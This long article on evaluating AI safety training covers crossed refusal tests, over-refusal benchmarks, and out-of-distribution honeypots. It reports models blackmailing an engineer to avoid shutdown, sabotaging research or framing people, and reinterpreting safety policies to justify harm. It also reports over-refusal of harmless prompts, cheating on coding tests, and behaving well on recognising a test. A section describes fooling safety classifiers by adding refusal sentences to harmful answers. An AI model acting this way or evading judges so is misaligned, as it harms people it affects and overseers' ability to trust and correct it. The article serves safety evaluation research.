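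Two models can have the same average effects but let through different shares of harmful requests. A model that refuses only when the cue and the harm are both present has a cue effect of 50 percentage points and a harm effect of 50. So does a model that always refuses when both are present, never refuses when both are absent, and refuses half the time when only one is present. The first model lets through every harmful request that lacks the cue, and the second lets through half of them. An evaluator should therefore publish the refusal rate for each of the four combinations of cue and harm, along with the averages.

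With n prompts in each cell, the standard error of either effect is ½ √[Σ r(1 − r)/n], summed over the four cells. At 200 prompts per cell, that is 2.6 points for A and 1.6 for B, so the 95% margins are about 5 and 3 points. The 48.5-point gap between their cue effects is far larger than these margins. But the margin on the difference between two checkpoints that both resemble A is about 7 points, so a 5-point improvement could easily be noise.

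The formula assumes independent prompts. Many evaluators instead write four versions of each scenario, which is a better design because the topic stays the same across the cells. They should then calculate the effects within each scenario and treat the scenario as the unit of sampling, because ten variations on one scenario provide less information than ten different scenarios.

### Grammatical form as a cue

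Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, ran a crossed test in which the cue was grammatical form. They started with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless look-alikes, all phrased as commands. A language model rewrote each one in seven other forms, such as a conditional or a question in the past tense, and the researchers inspected samples by hand. Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, gave these results for commands and conditionals:

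| | Command | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refused 100 of 100 | refused 76 of 100 |
| Harmless look-alike | refused 25 of 100 | refused 8 of 100 |

The formulas above give an effect of 20.5 points for form and 71.5 for harm, with a standard error of 3.3. Gemma's refusals tracked harm much better than checkpoint A's, but they also depended partly on whether it was given an order.

The gap grew when the researchers let the model answer each harmful prompt ten times and counted a failure if any answer was harmful. The model then failed 60 points more often on conditionals than on commands, compared with 24 points when it answered once. Across 16 models with up to 70 billion parameters, the increase ranged from 15 to 71 points, and the conditional was the worst form for every model. A test that samples one answer per prompt can therefore miss much of a cue effect that a persistent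 user would find.

In a separate control, Klerings and colleagues found no evidence that phrasing an everyday harmless request as a command led to refusal. The 17-point effect on harmless prompts appeared because those prompts resembled harmful ones. The researchers would have missed it if they had filled the harmless cells with everyday requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports a similar contrast for two defenses against jailbreaks. Both kept average refusal rates below 1% on science questions, mathematics and programming, but raised refusals of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones by 8 and 16 points over the undefended model.

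The cue plausibly comes from the training data. In the post-training datasets of three open model families, between 59% and 87% of user prompts ended in a command. To test this connection, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on a general instruction mix with different sets of safety examples. When all the safety examples were commands, the model gave a harmful answer within ten tries to 85% of the harmful conditionals and none of the harmful commands. When the safety examples came in many forms, the rate fell to 8% for conditionals but rose to 23% for commands, perhaps because fewer of the safety examples were now commands while most of the other training prompts still were.

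### Invariance and sensitivity

An invariance test changes the surface of a prompt but not the harm, so the model's decision should stay the same. A sensitivity test changes the harm but as little of the surface as possible, so the decision should flip. In a crossed test, the cue effect measures failures of invariance and the harm effect measures sensitivity. An evaluator needs both measurements because a model that refuses everything passes every invariance test.

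Invariance tests are useful where people disagree about the right answer, because the evaluator only has to compare a model's answers with each other. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) used one to test whether eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Each model listed these features for 1,000 short generated cases, then repeated the task on the same cases with one of three kinds of noise: an unrelated short story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated earlier conversation.

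The researchers compared the lists with an embedding model, which turns text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. They measured similarity by the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 when the directions are identical. To set a floor for each model, they compared its answers to 500 pairs of unrelated cases, which gave floors between 0.57 and 0.69. The average similarity between answers to the clean and noisy versions of the same case ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, and every model exceeded its floor by about 0.16 or more under every kind of noise. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but it had much less effect on what those features were about.

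This result is favorable, and the researchers checked that their measure could have produced an unfavorable one. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below the average floor under several kinds of noise. The floor is still an easy standard, since answers to the same case ought to be more alike than answers to unrelated cases. A stricter standard would be the similarity between repeated answers to one clean case. The researchers also point out that a model producing the same generic list every time would score perfectly. A sensitivity test would catch this by changing one fact that matters and checking whether the list changes accordingly.

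The result is also more favorable than in the 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues, where several models did worse than laypeople on new scenarios. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the scenarios also differ in their surface cues. Published test cases usually contain verbs such as "steal", "lie" or "save", which signal what is at stake. The researchers removed such morally loaded language from the 2025 scenarios. For the 2026 cases, they preferred candidates that scored high on a dictionary of moral words, so a model could often find the relevant facts by following the vocabulary. They partly guarded against this by adding moral considerations that do not matter in the case. Testing every combination of moral vocabulary and moral relevance would show which of the two the models follow.

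A stable list of features doesn't imply stable behavior either. Models may recognize the same considerations each time but weigh them differently, which could explain why their choices swung when Libert and colleagues changed the wording. A test of safe behavior therefore has to measure what the model does.

### A rule that an agent half learned

*Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) tested both directions on agents that manage simulated purchases. An agent should withdraw a planned action when a fact or permission behind it fails, unless a listed alternative still supports the action. Abouzahra fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 3,000 scenarios without such alternatives, so a failed condition was a reliable cue for withdrawal. Three other copies were trained on a richer set that included alternatives.

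In the test scenarios, 34 actions had lost one source of support but kept another. The first checkpoint wrongly withdrew 26 of them, even though its prompt stated the exception and gave a worked example. The other three withdrew at most one each. The overall score made this failure look much smaller because most decisions in a scenario did not involve the exception. On the scenarios with surviving alternatives, the first checkpoint agreed with the correct policy on 84% of decisions, compared with 97% for the others.

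The same model without this training wrongly withdrew none of the 34 actions, but it also made no more than 5% of the withdrawals that the policy required. It scored perfectly on the exception because it hardly ever withdrew anything, and only the test of required withdrawals revealed this.

Results were less encouraging for a second rule, under which some permissions lapse when the permission above them is revoked and others remain valid. The original checkpoint correctly withdrew 13 of 55 actions that had lost their permission and kept 12 of 18 that had not. The checkpoints with richer training withdrew 26 to 41 of the 55 but kept only 6 to 9 of the 18. This looks more like a greater tendency to withdraw actions than a better grasp of the rule.

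Abouzahra trained each version only once, and the richer scenarios differed from the originals in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which change removed the first error. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 26 errors versus at most one. An earlier version of the original training also produced 15 or 16 errors in 34.

### XSTest and its successors

The best-known test of this kind for chatbots is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023. It contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, in ten categories, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Evaluators score the two sets separately. For example, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on fixed refusals refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts and 76% of the harmful ones.

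XSTest covers only the rows of the crossed design where the cue is present, because its harmful contrasts generally keep the alarming word that appears in its harmless prompts. It would detect that checkpoint A refuses 55% of harmless prompts with the cue, but not that A answers 60% of harmful prompts without it. A developer could fix A's XSTest score by training it on harmless look-alikes, and A could still answer those harmful prompts as often as before.

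Current models also refuse very few of the harmless prompts in XSTest. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on several public benchmarks. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts (one to seven out of 250), compared with 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a 2025 set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. XSTest is therefore still useful for detecting a badly over-cautious checkpoint, but not for ranking good ones.

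Newer tests differ in what they hold constant. OR-Bench extends the XSTest approach to 80,000 prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs requests about the same event or institution, one for a factual explanation and the other for persuasive writing. It also uses a grid to combine dangerous-looking words with innocent contexts, such as "shoot" in competitive gaming or "attack" in election campaign analysis.

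*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) varies the harm within a fixed task. Its 141 prompts form 47 triples about computational protein design. The three prompts in a triple request the same kind of work, but one has a benign biological target, one a borderline target, and one a dual-use target, meaning that research on it could also help someone cause harm. Prompt length did not differ significantly between the risk levels, and every model received the same short system prompt.

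Youden's J measures discrimination as the refusal rate on prompts that call for refusal minus the rate on prompts that do not. This is the harm effect for a single type of framing. In May 2026, refusal rates for 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement on dual-use prompts. A developer who looked only at the refusal rate could mistake a more cautious model for one that is better at telling which prompts call for refusal.

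J shows that a model responds to some difference between the risk levels, but that difference may not be the risk itself. In one published sample triple, the dual-use prompt describes its target as a toxin under government control, so a model could refuse because of that description alone. Testing this would require a fourth version of the prompt that keeps the dangerous target but leaves out the description.

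Refusals may also come from outside the checkpoint. Commercial providers often put a separate filter in front of the model, which is why Jordan logged the filter's blocks separately. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, and they attribute this more to how users access the models than to the models' weights. An evaluator judging a checkpoint should run the weights without the filter.

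### Judges that take an apology for safety

All of these rates depend on a judge, usually a classifier or another language model, to decide whether each answer was a refusal. The judge can learn shortcuts too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* audited training data and found refusals labeled almost exclusively as unharmful. To test whether judges treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is harmless, it added a refusal sentence, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", to the beginning of 282 harmful responses from the WildGuardTest benchmark, leaving the harmful content unchanged. As controls, it added unrelated or neutral sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris". It counted a failure when at least one of three refusal sentences changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful, and scored the three controls the same way.

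| Safety classifier | Failures with refusal sentences | Failures with controls |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had recognized only 67% of the responses as harmful before the refusal sentence was added, so the addition made it miss more than half of those it had caught. Adding only "I cannot" changed 4.6% of verdicts, while adding the full sentence changed 21.4%. On a second benchmark, putting a refusal sentence at the end of harmful responses instead of the beginning caused WildGuard to fail on 59% of them and the small version of LlamaGuard 3 on 39%.

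The first three classifiers learned from the imbalanced data, while the last two learned from data that included 5,200 additional safe responses in varied styles, such as explanations and offers of other help. This is consistent with the imbalance causing the shortcut, although the classifiers also differ in other ways. Disabling a small share of the internal components in seven classifiers reduced their average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

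A judge with this shortcut records a refusal when a checkpoint apologizes and then helps. If the checkpoint apologizes mainly when the cue is present, the error will inflate the refusal rates in those cells and distort both effects. Klerings and colleagues used WildGuard as the judge in their test of grammatical form. They labeled 120 answers by hand, and their labels differed from WildGuard's on ten. In nine of the ten, WildGuard had recorded a refusal where the human label was compliance, so the published refusal rates may be somewhat too high.

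Other judges make the opposite error. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an automatic judge recorded low refusal rates for Anthropic's models on harmful prompts because the models directed users to support services without refusing outright, even though they didn't provide the harmful help. A harm classifier is also unsuitable for measuring over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that refusing a harmless question produces harmless text, so the classifier labels the refusal safe.

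It helps to have the judge score separately whether the response declines and whether it provides what the user asked for. Weidener and colleagues used a graded scale and found that nine of 18 models often hedged but still helped with dual-use prompts, which a yes-or-no measure cannot show. An evaluator can also test the judge itself on four groups of responses, with harmful or harmless content and with or without an apology. Hand-checking a sample from each group then shows whether the judge's errors differ between groups.

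### Edits that change too much

A crossed test assumes that changing the cue does not change the harm. But adding "for a chemistry class" to a request may change its likely purpose as well as its wording, so a model that changes its answer may be right to do so. Even a careful benchmark can have uncertain labels in borderline cases. *CourtGuard* (2026) points to XSTest's privacy questions, where the answer may depend on whether a fact is already public.

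Automatic editing often makes such mistakes. *SAFETYPAIRS* (Helbling, Palaskar et al., 2025) used an image editor to remove whatever made a picture unsafe under a written policy while leaving the rest unchanged. An automatic check found that 72% of the edits failed to change the right things, and human reviewers rejected 23% of the remainder, so only about one edit in five was usable. Evaluators who generate text variants automatically should also expect some failures, and should have people who have not seen the model's answers rate the harm of each version.

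Matched pairs also allow a stricter score, which gives a model credit only if it judges both members correctly. On the pictures that passed review, the most common error was calling both versions safe, followed by calling both unsafe. A model that makes either error still gets 50% accuracy on the pair without showing that it noticed the difference.

An edit can also make a prompt strange or hard to follow, and a confused model can look safe. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 64.3% of harmful requests in English and 52.7% in four languages with less training data, but they did not refuse more often in those languages. The researchers also had the models summarize each request to check comprehension. When a model understood the request, harmful answers were no less common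 in the other languages (71.0%, compared with 67.9% in English). When it did not, they fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the other languages. The same check works for any rewritten prompt. Evaluators should also measure how often a checkpoint answers harmless prompts with the same odd wording, since a model that fails on those may be confused.

### Cues nobody thought to test

If varying a cue has little effect on a model's behavior, the test rules out reliance on that cue only, and the model may still rely on others. *Which Words a Model Fears* measured how individual words changed refusal in eight models, by inserting a word into a prompt or replacing one already there. The researchers had expected "educational", "professional" and "fictional" to make models less likely to refuse. Those words did not have that effect, but words associated with a literary style, such as "poetic", did.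 A crossed test built on the expected words would have suggested that the models were robust.

The effects also varied between models, although 60 words were among the 1% most likely to induce refusal in all eight. An evaluator should therefore choose cues by measuring their effects on the checkpoint under test, and include the refusal triggers and other candidates from an audit of its training data. Some of the largest measured effects will be due to chance, so the crossed test needs fresh prompts to avoid overestimating them.

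### Tests that leak into training

Once a crossed test becomes public, developers can train on its prompts or on close copies, deliberately or by accident. XSTest has been available since 2023, so a near-perfect score may reflect either general improvement or familiarity with its 250 harmless prompts. Checking for exact duplicates is not enough to rule out familiarity. In Abouzahra's records, no training prompt exactly matched a test prompt, but the richer training scenarios taught the same exceptions that the tests covered, and Abouzahra developed those scenarios alongside earlier evaluations.

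The low error rates on surviving alternatives therefore show that the model could apply an exception it had seen to new scenarios, but they are weaker evidence that it had learned the general rule. The fine-tuned checkpoints usually failed a requirement that neither training set covered, which was to limit the last action in a prohibited combination. They met it in zero to three of 19 cases, while an untrained 7-billion-parameter model met it in 14. Training on the test distribution can produce this pattern at a much larger scale.

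An evaluator can check for leakage by writing new scenarios to the same specification after the developer has fixed the training data, then comparing scores on the old and new sets. If the sets are equally difficult, a model that learned the distinction should do about as well on both, while one that learned the published prompts should do worse on the new set. Kilov and colleagues took a related precaution in 2025 by building their second set of moral scenarios from an unpublished collection.

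## Testing behavior far from the training data

Crossed tests vary a cue that the evaluator has already identified. To catch unidentified cues, an evaluator can test the model on inputs very different from the training data. Many surface features change at once in these inputs, including ones the evaluator hasn't thought of, so the cue that a shortcut depends on is likely to be absent. A mechanism that tracks harm should still work.

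### Four kinds of distance

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a checkpoint on chats in which a user asks for help hiding a product defect from a safety regulator, and the model declines and explains why. An evaluator could then write the tests below, where each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| New element | Test |
|---|---|
| Wording | The user asks for the same help in slang, or as a hypothetical |
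| Topic | The user asks for help hiding a payment from investors |
| Format | The model is an agent with access to the company's files, and the user tells it to delete the payment from the accounts |
| Role | Nobody asks for anything improper. The agent finds the hidden payment itself, learns that the manager who made it plans to replace the agent, and could use the secret as leverage |

In the last test, the model faces the temptation itself instead of advising someone else. Each row keeps the earlier changes and adds a new one, so when safe behavior first breaks down, the newest change is the likely cause. A separate test that makes only that change can confirm this.

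The evaluator should also run every test on the checkpoint from before safety training, because some scenarios are more tempting than others. Suppose training cuts misaligned actions from 40% to 4% on a test close to the training data and from 10% to 8% on a distant one. Training removed 90% of the failures on the close test but only 20% on the distant one, which the final rates alone would not show. Tests at each distance should also include harmless tasks, to detect an agent that never acts or cannot operate its tools.

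### How much a distant pass is worth

Suppose an evaluator considers a general mechanism and a bundle of shortcuts equally likely, and expects the mechanism to pass a distant test 90% of the time and the shortcuts to pass it 30% of the time. A pass then raises the probability of a general mechanism from 50% to 75%. If the mechanism would also pass a nearby test 90% of the time, but the shortcuts would pass it 85% of the time, a pass on that test raises the probability only to 51%.

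These numbers are invented, but a shortcut will always have some chance of passing. The evaluator may have overlooked a cue that the distant test shares with the training data, such as the solemn tone of an ethical dilemma. The model may also behave well because it recognizes the test. A mechanism can also be general without being the intended one. For example, a model that defers to whoever is in charge would pass many tests about accepting oversight, but fail when the person in charge is committing fraud.

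Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, give a formal account of when good behavior should carry over. They separate the meaning of a prompt from its surface, and consider a wrapper, such as a role-play frame, that shifts the surface but leaves the meaning alone. In a simplified linear model, the average shift D in the model's internal representation satisfies

D ≤ ρ [(cos α / κ) √(E/μ) + L sin α].

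Here ρ is the size of the surface shift, and α is the angle between that shift and the kinds of surface variation that training covered. E is the model's remaining error on the training questions, κ and μ measure how widely those questions varied in surface and meaning, and L is the model's sensitivity to surface changes that training never covered. When α is near zero, low training error keeps D small. When α is near 90 degrees, the bound depends almost entirely on L, which the training data do not control, so the model might still behave well but its training does not guarantee it.

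The researchers did not measure these quantities, but they did test whether training carried over to a very different task. They trained small reasoning models on 72,000 trick questions, such as whether deleting all the wrong answers makes homework completely correct, and then tested them on jailbreaks without any safety training in between. On the WildJailbreak benchmark, the share of answers that a safety classifier flagged fell from 83% to 72% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 82% to 64% for Qwen3-4B. On a second benchmark, it fell from 59% to 50% for the DeepSeek model but rose from 38% to 40% for Qwen3-4B. Just under 1% of the trick questions concerned safety, and the researchers did not try removing them.

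### Training against a blackmail test

In Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* experiments, models from several companies acted as agents in simulated workplaces, and some of them, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed public study of how safety training carries over to situations far from the training data, traces this behavior mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat without tools, so the blackmail scenarios differed from it in both format and role.

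The main test used three honeypots, scenarios that offer a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage a competitor's research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the misaligned action 22% of the time, averaged across the three scenarios. Anthropic had pretrained the model before publishing the scenarios, so the model could not have learned about them from the published reports.

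The researchers first tried training on generated scenarios that closely resembled the honeypots. They had the model respond to these scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which it did not misbehave. SFT on these transcripts reduced misaligned actions only to 15%. Filtering the transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in RL at the time was even less effective.

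Next, the researchers changed how the model explained its choice. While generating the transcripts, they added an instruction to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), for example to weigh its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training. The model's actions in the transcripts were as safe as before, but it now reasoned through the ethics of the situation instead of passing over the temptation. Training on transcripts generated with the best version of the instruction lowered the rate to about 3%. The amount of data does not explain the difference, because some of the comparisons gave similar results when repeated with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset.

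In the most distant training set, the "difficult advice" data, the user faces the temptation rather than the model. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model advises them. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defenses that act without human approval. The model declines to name a number, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

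| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, safe actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without revising the prompts | | 2% |
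| Advice, without revising the answers | | 19% |

On the honeypots, the model trained on the advice data matched one trained on a set 28 times larger that resembled the test far more closely, so those scores alone gave no reason to prefer the advice-trained model. But that model had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. It scored ahead of the models trained on either size of the test-like set.

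Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very different from the honeypots, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one.

The last two rows of the table come from ablations, in which the researchers left out one step of the process that produced the advice data. In the full process, Claude drafts a scenario, revises it, answers it with access to part of Anthropic's constitution (the company's description of how Claude should think and behave), and then rewrites the answer to follow the constitution more closely. Leaving out the scenario revision made no measurable difference, but leaving out the final rewrite removed most of the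 benefit. Conversations on the same subjects with less careful answers brought little improvement, so the subject matter cannot explain the gain.

It is less clear what the better answers taught the model. Kutasov and colleagues believe the answers teach ethical reasoning as well as correct choices, but the rewrite could also change the amount of detail, the tone and the advice itself, and the researchers did not vary these separately. The reasoning here is the explanation that a user sees, because the researchers turned off the model's private reasoning in all of these datasets.

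The advice data were also closer to the test than their format suggests. The process for generating them began with a summary of the worrying behavior, in which a model takes extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude picked principles from the constitution that seemed relevant to that behavior. So although training and test differed in role, format and setting, both concerned whether a good end justifies getting around the rules. The experiment supports the view that a model can carry a principle from advising to acting, but it is weaker evidence about principles that the advice did not cover.

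### Names, recitation and the word "you"

Changing the AI's name in a scenario is an easy way to test whether safe behavior belongs to the model in general or to one character it plays. Kutasov and colleagues did this with a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, keeping the harm the same in every version. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude, although the rate was still quite high under its own name. The researchers conclude that the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of AIs, partly from science fiction, when a scenario pulls it away from the Claude character. An unfamiliar name may also make the scenario seem more like a story, which could explain some of the difference.

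If pretraining supplied those expectations, more text of the same kind might change them. The researchers used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on generated articles, stories or papers to give it a belief or a picture of itself. Training on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced misaligned actions, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A much larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

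A model trained this way might learn only to recite the constitution. To check, the researchers compared models trained on different collections of documents and then on the same small, generic set of chat transcripts. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less, which makes pure memorization less likely. However, the models also differed in how many documents they had seen, and more documents could improve recall and behavior separately. The smaller collections also had a somewhat different makeup. In another experiment, RL improved factual recall without improving the open-ended scores.

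Models also answered differently when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" than when they asked "what do you think". The difference remained after SFT on high-quality answers that followed the constitution, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what Claude is supposed to value without fully treating itself as Claude. An evaluator who asks only what Claude thinks may therefore overestimate how far training has changed the model.

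The benefits of SDF lasted through later training, at least in the setting the researchers tried. They ran RL on four versions of a small Claude model, using environments aimed at harmlessness. The versions that had been trained on the constitutional documents still did better than the others on the honeypots, the questions about the constitution, and a light version of the automated assessment.

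They also added tool descriptions and more elaborate system prompts to ordinary chat tasks in the RL environments. This made honeypot scores improve faster, even though the tools were never useful and the users' messages stayed the same. Varying the format alone, with no new lesson about ethics, helped a model behave better in a format far from the training data.

### One set of demonstrations, two lessons

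*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that identical demonstrations can teach different things. Midtraining adds a stage between pretraining and post-training, and a model spec is a document describing how a model should behave. The researchers wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One attributed them to a taste for affordable things and the other to a taste for American things. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same chats about cheese.

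The two models differed on topics other than cheese. The affordability model preferred cheaper art, transportation and fashion, while the America model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect. A test about cheese could not have distinguished the models, nor could anyone have predicted either result by reading the cheese chats.

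The same method also worked on a problem closer to safety. The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation and goal protection that explains, for instance, how fear of termination can distort judgment. They midtrained two Qwen models on it, fine-tuned them on single-turn conversations, and tested them as company email agents that discover they may be replaced. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning about the spec, without midtraining, left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively.

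That advantage shrank as fine-tuning data grew. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero with or without midtraining. The test can't distinguish the two methods at that point, though a harder one might.

The researchers also compared three specs that shared five core rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third added many detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced misaligned actions, but they differed more in how often the model reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful act. For Qwen2.5-32B, this rate was 20% with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations therefore seem to help most where a model could follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, although detailed subrules also helped.

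### A negative result at OpenAI

A similar experiment at another company, using documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), had much less success. Tice, Radmard and colleagues had generated millions of articles, stories and lecture transcripts in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the aligned option. In their own study, adding these documents to the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model reduced its misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the multiple-choice questions that had inspired the documents. On textbook questions for which they had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the gain remained after SFT and DPO.

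OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to repeat this in a pipeline closer to a commercial one. The researchers midtrained one copy of a pretrained model, the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, on about 340 million tokens of stories about aligned AIs, and a second copy on the same amount of text about misaligned AIs. A third copy skipped midtraining. All three then had SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training, so that any difference in alignment would come from the documents.

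The results grew weaker with distance:

- On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked as expected, with the aligned stories first and the misaligned ones last. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.
- On seven chat evaluations, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned stories mostly scored about the same, and both did as well as or better than the copy that had seen neither. On a benchmark of difficult tradeoffs affecting human well-being, the copy trained on misaligned stories did better than the one trained on aligned stories.
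- On agent tasks, including tests for secret rule-breaking and coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the average scores did not differ significantly.

Without the control copy trained on misaligned stories, the improvement on chat evaluations would have looked like successful transfer of good values. But stories about bad AIs produced a similar improvement, so the researchers suggest that both sets of documents may only have made the topic of alignment more prominent to the model. An evaluator can check any training method the same way by adding a comparison set with the same subject and the opposite lesson.

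### What could explain the difference

The two companies' findings conflict less than their headlines do. In one of the seven chat evaluations, a version of the blackmail scenario, the aligned stories helped compared with both the misaligned stories and no stories. The findings differ on how broad the effect is. Kutasov and colleagues found improvement on a wide automated assessment as well as on the honeypots, whereas OpenAI found little consistent effect beyond the questions closest to its documents.

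Later training is one likely cause. OpenAI's copies went through RL for reasoning with no safety component, while Anthropic used RL environments aimed at harmlessness, which could have reinforced the documents' effect. The model spec experiments support this explanation, since documents plus demonstrations of good behavior worked much better than either alone. But demonstrations cannot be the full explanation, because Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail even when only a generic set of chats followed them.

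The documents also differed in content. OpenAI's stories portrayed AIs making particular choices, with some account of why they avoided the alternative. Anthropic's documents discussed a full constitution from many angles, and its fiction described a character's reasoning and state of mind at length. This fits the finding that explanations matter, but nobody has put both sets of documents through both pipelines, which would separate the effect of content from that of later training. OpenAI's model also started with much higher scores on the nearby questions, so it had less room to improve.

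Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, provide independent evidence about later training. They invented a trading world in which a model assigns ships' crews to jobs, either by following a charter of rules or by taking the cheapest bid. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest bid led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In a second run, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the cheapest bid, and the model then followed the charter only 13% of the time.

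The change was not visible in conversation, where both versions of the model knew the charter's rules about equally well and endorsed the charter at roughly equal rates. In this setting, recitation did not predict behavior at all, so the correlation between the two that Kutasov and colleagues observed across their own models will not hold everywhere, and an evaluator has to measure the model's choices.

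Replacing SFT with RL also weakened the effect. In a smaller Gemma model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 when followed by RL without written reasoning. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

The fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven rules, and rule-following transferred only partly to the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two 53% of the time after midtraining on the charter, compared with 19% after midtraining on unrelated text. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved less, from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the worked examples of those two rules in the midtraining documents with general descriptions.

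Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in a simple artificial world, with public methods that may be worse than those AI companies use internally. Even so, a reversal from 90% to 13% is too large to dismiss as noise. It gives the best available explanation of why results differ between laboratories: documents can determine which lesson a model draws from ambiguous training, but a small amount of later training with a clear contrary lesson can override them. Real post-training datasets are large and mixed, and probably contain some examples that teach a contrary lesson. A checkpoint that passed tests far from the training data after midtraining therefore needs the same tests again after every later stage.

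### Keep some tests unseen

Once a developer trains on scenarios that resemble a test, the test mostly measures whether that training worked and loses its value as evidence about other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call their own honeypot training risky for this reason, since it reduces the ability to detect misalignment without much reducing misalignment in general. They avoided the problem when they trained on their advice data, because they left the honeypots out of training.

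A test can also lose value even when nobody trains on it. Developers use test scores to choose between datasets, as Kutasov and colleagues did over many rounds, and each choice favors whatever does well on that test. A dataset can also score well by chance. Suppose a developer compares 20 versions of a dataset on 200 runs each, and the models trained on them all have a true failure rate of 5%. The lowest measured rate among the 20 will be about 2.4% on average, and the developer would need a fresh test to find out that nothing had improved.

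An evaluator can divide the tests into a development group and a sealed group. Developers may use the development tests as often as they like. The sealed tests should come from different writers and cover formats and roles that the development tests lack, and the evaluator should withhold them until the developers have finalized the training data and picked a checkpoint. If a sealed result leads to a change in training, the evaluator moves those tests to the development group and writes new sealed ones.

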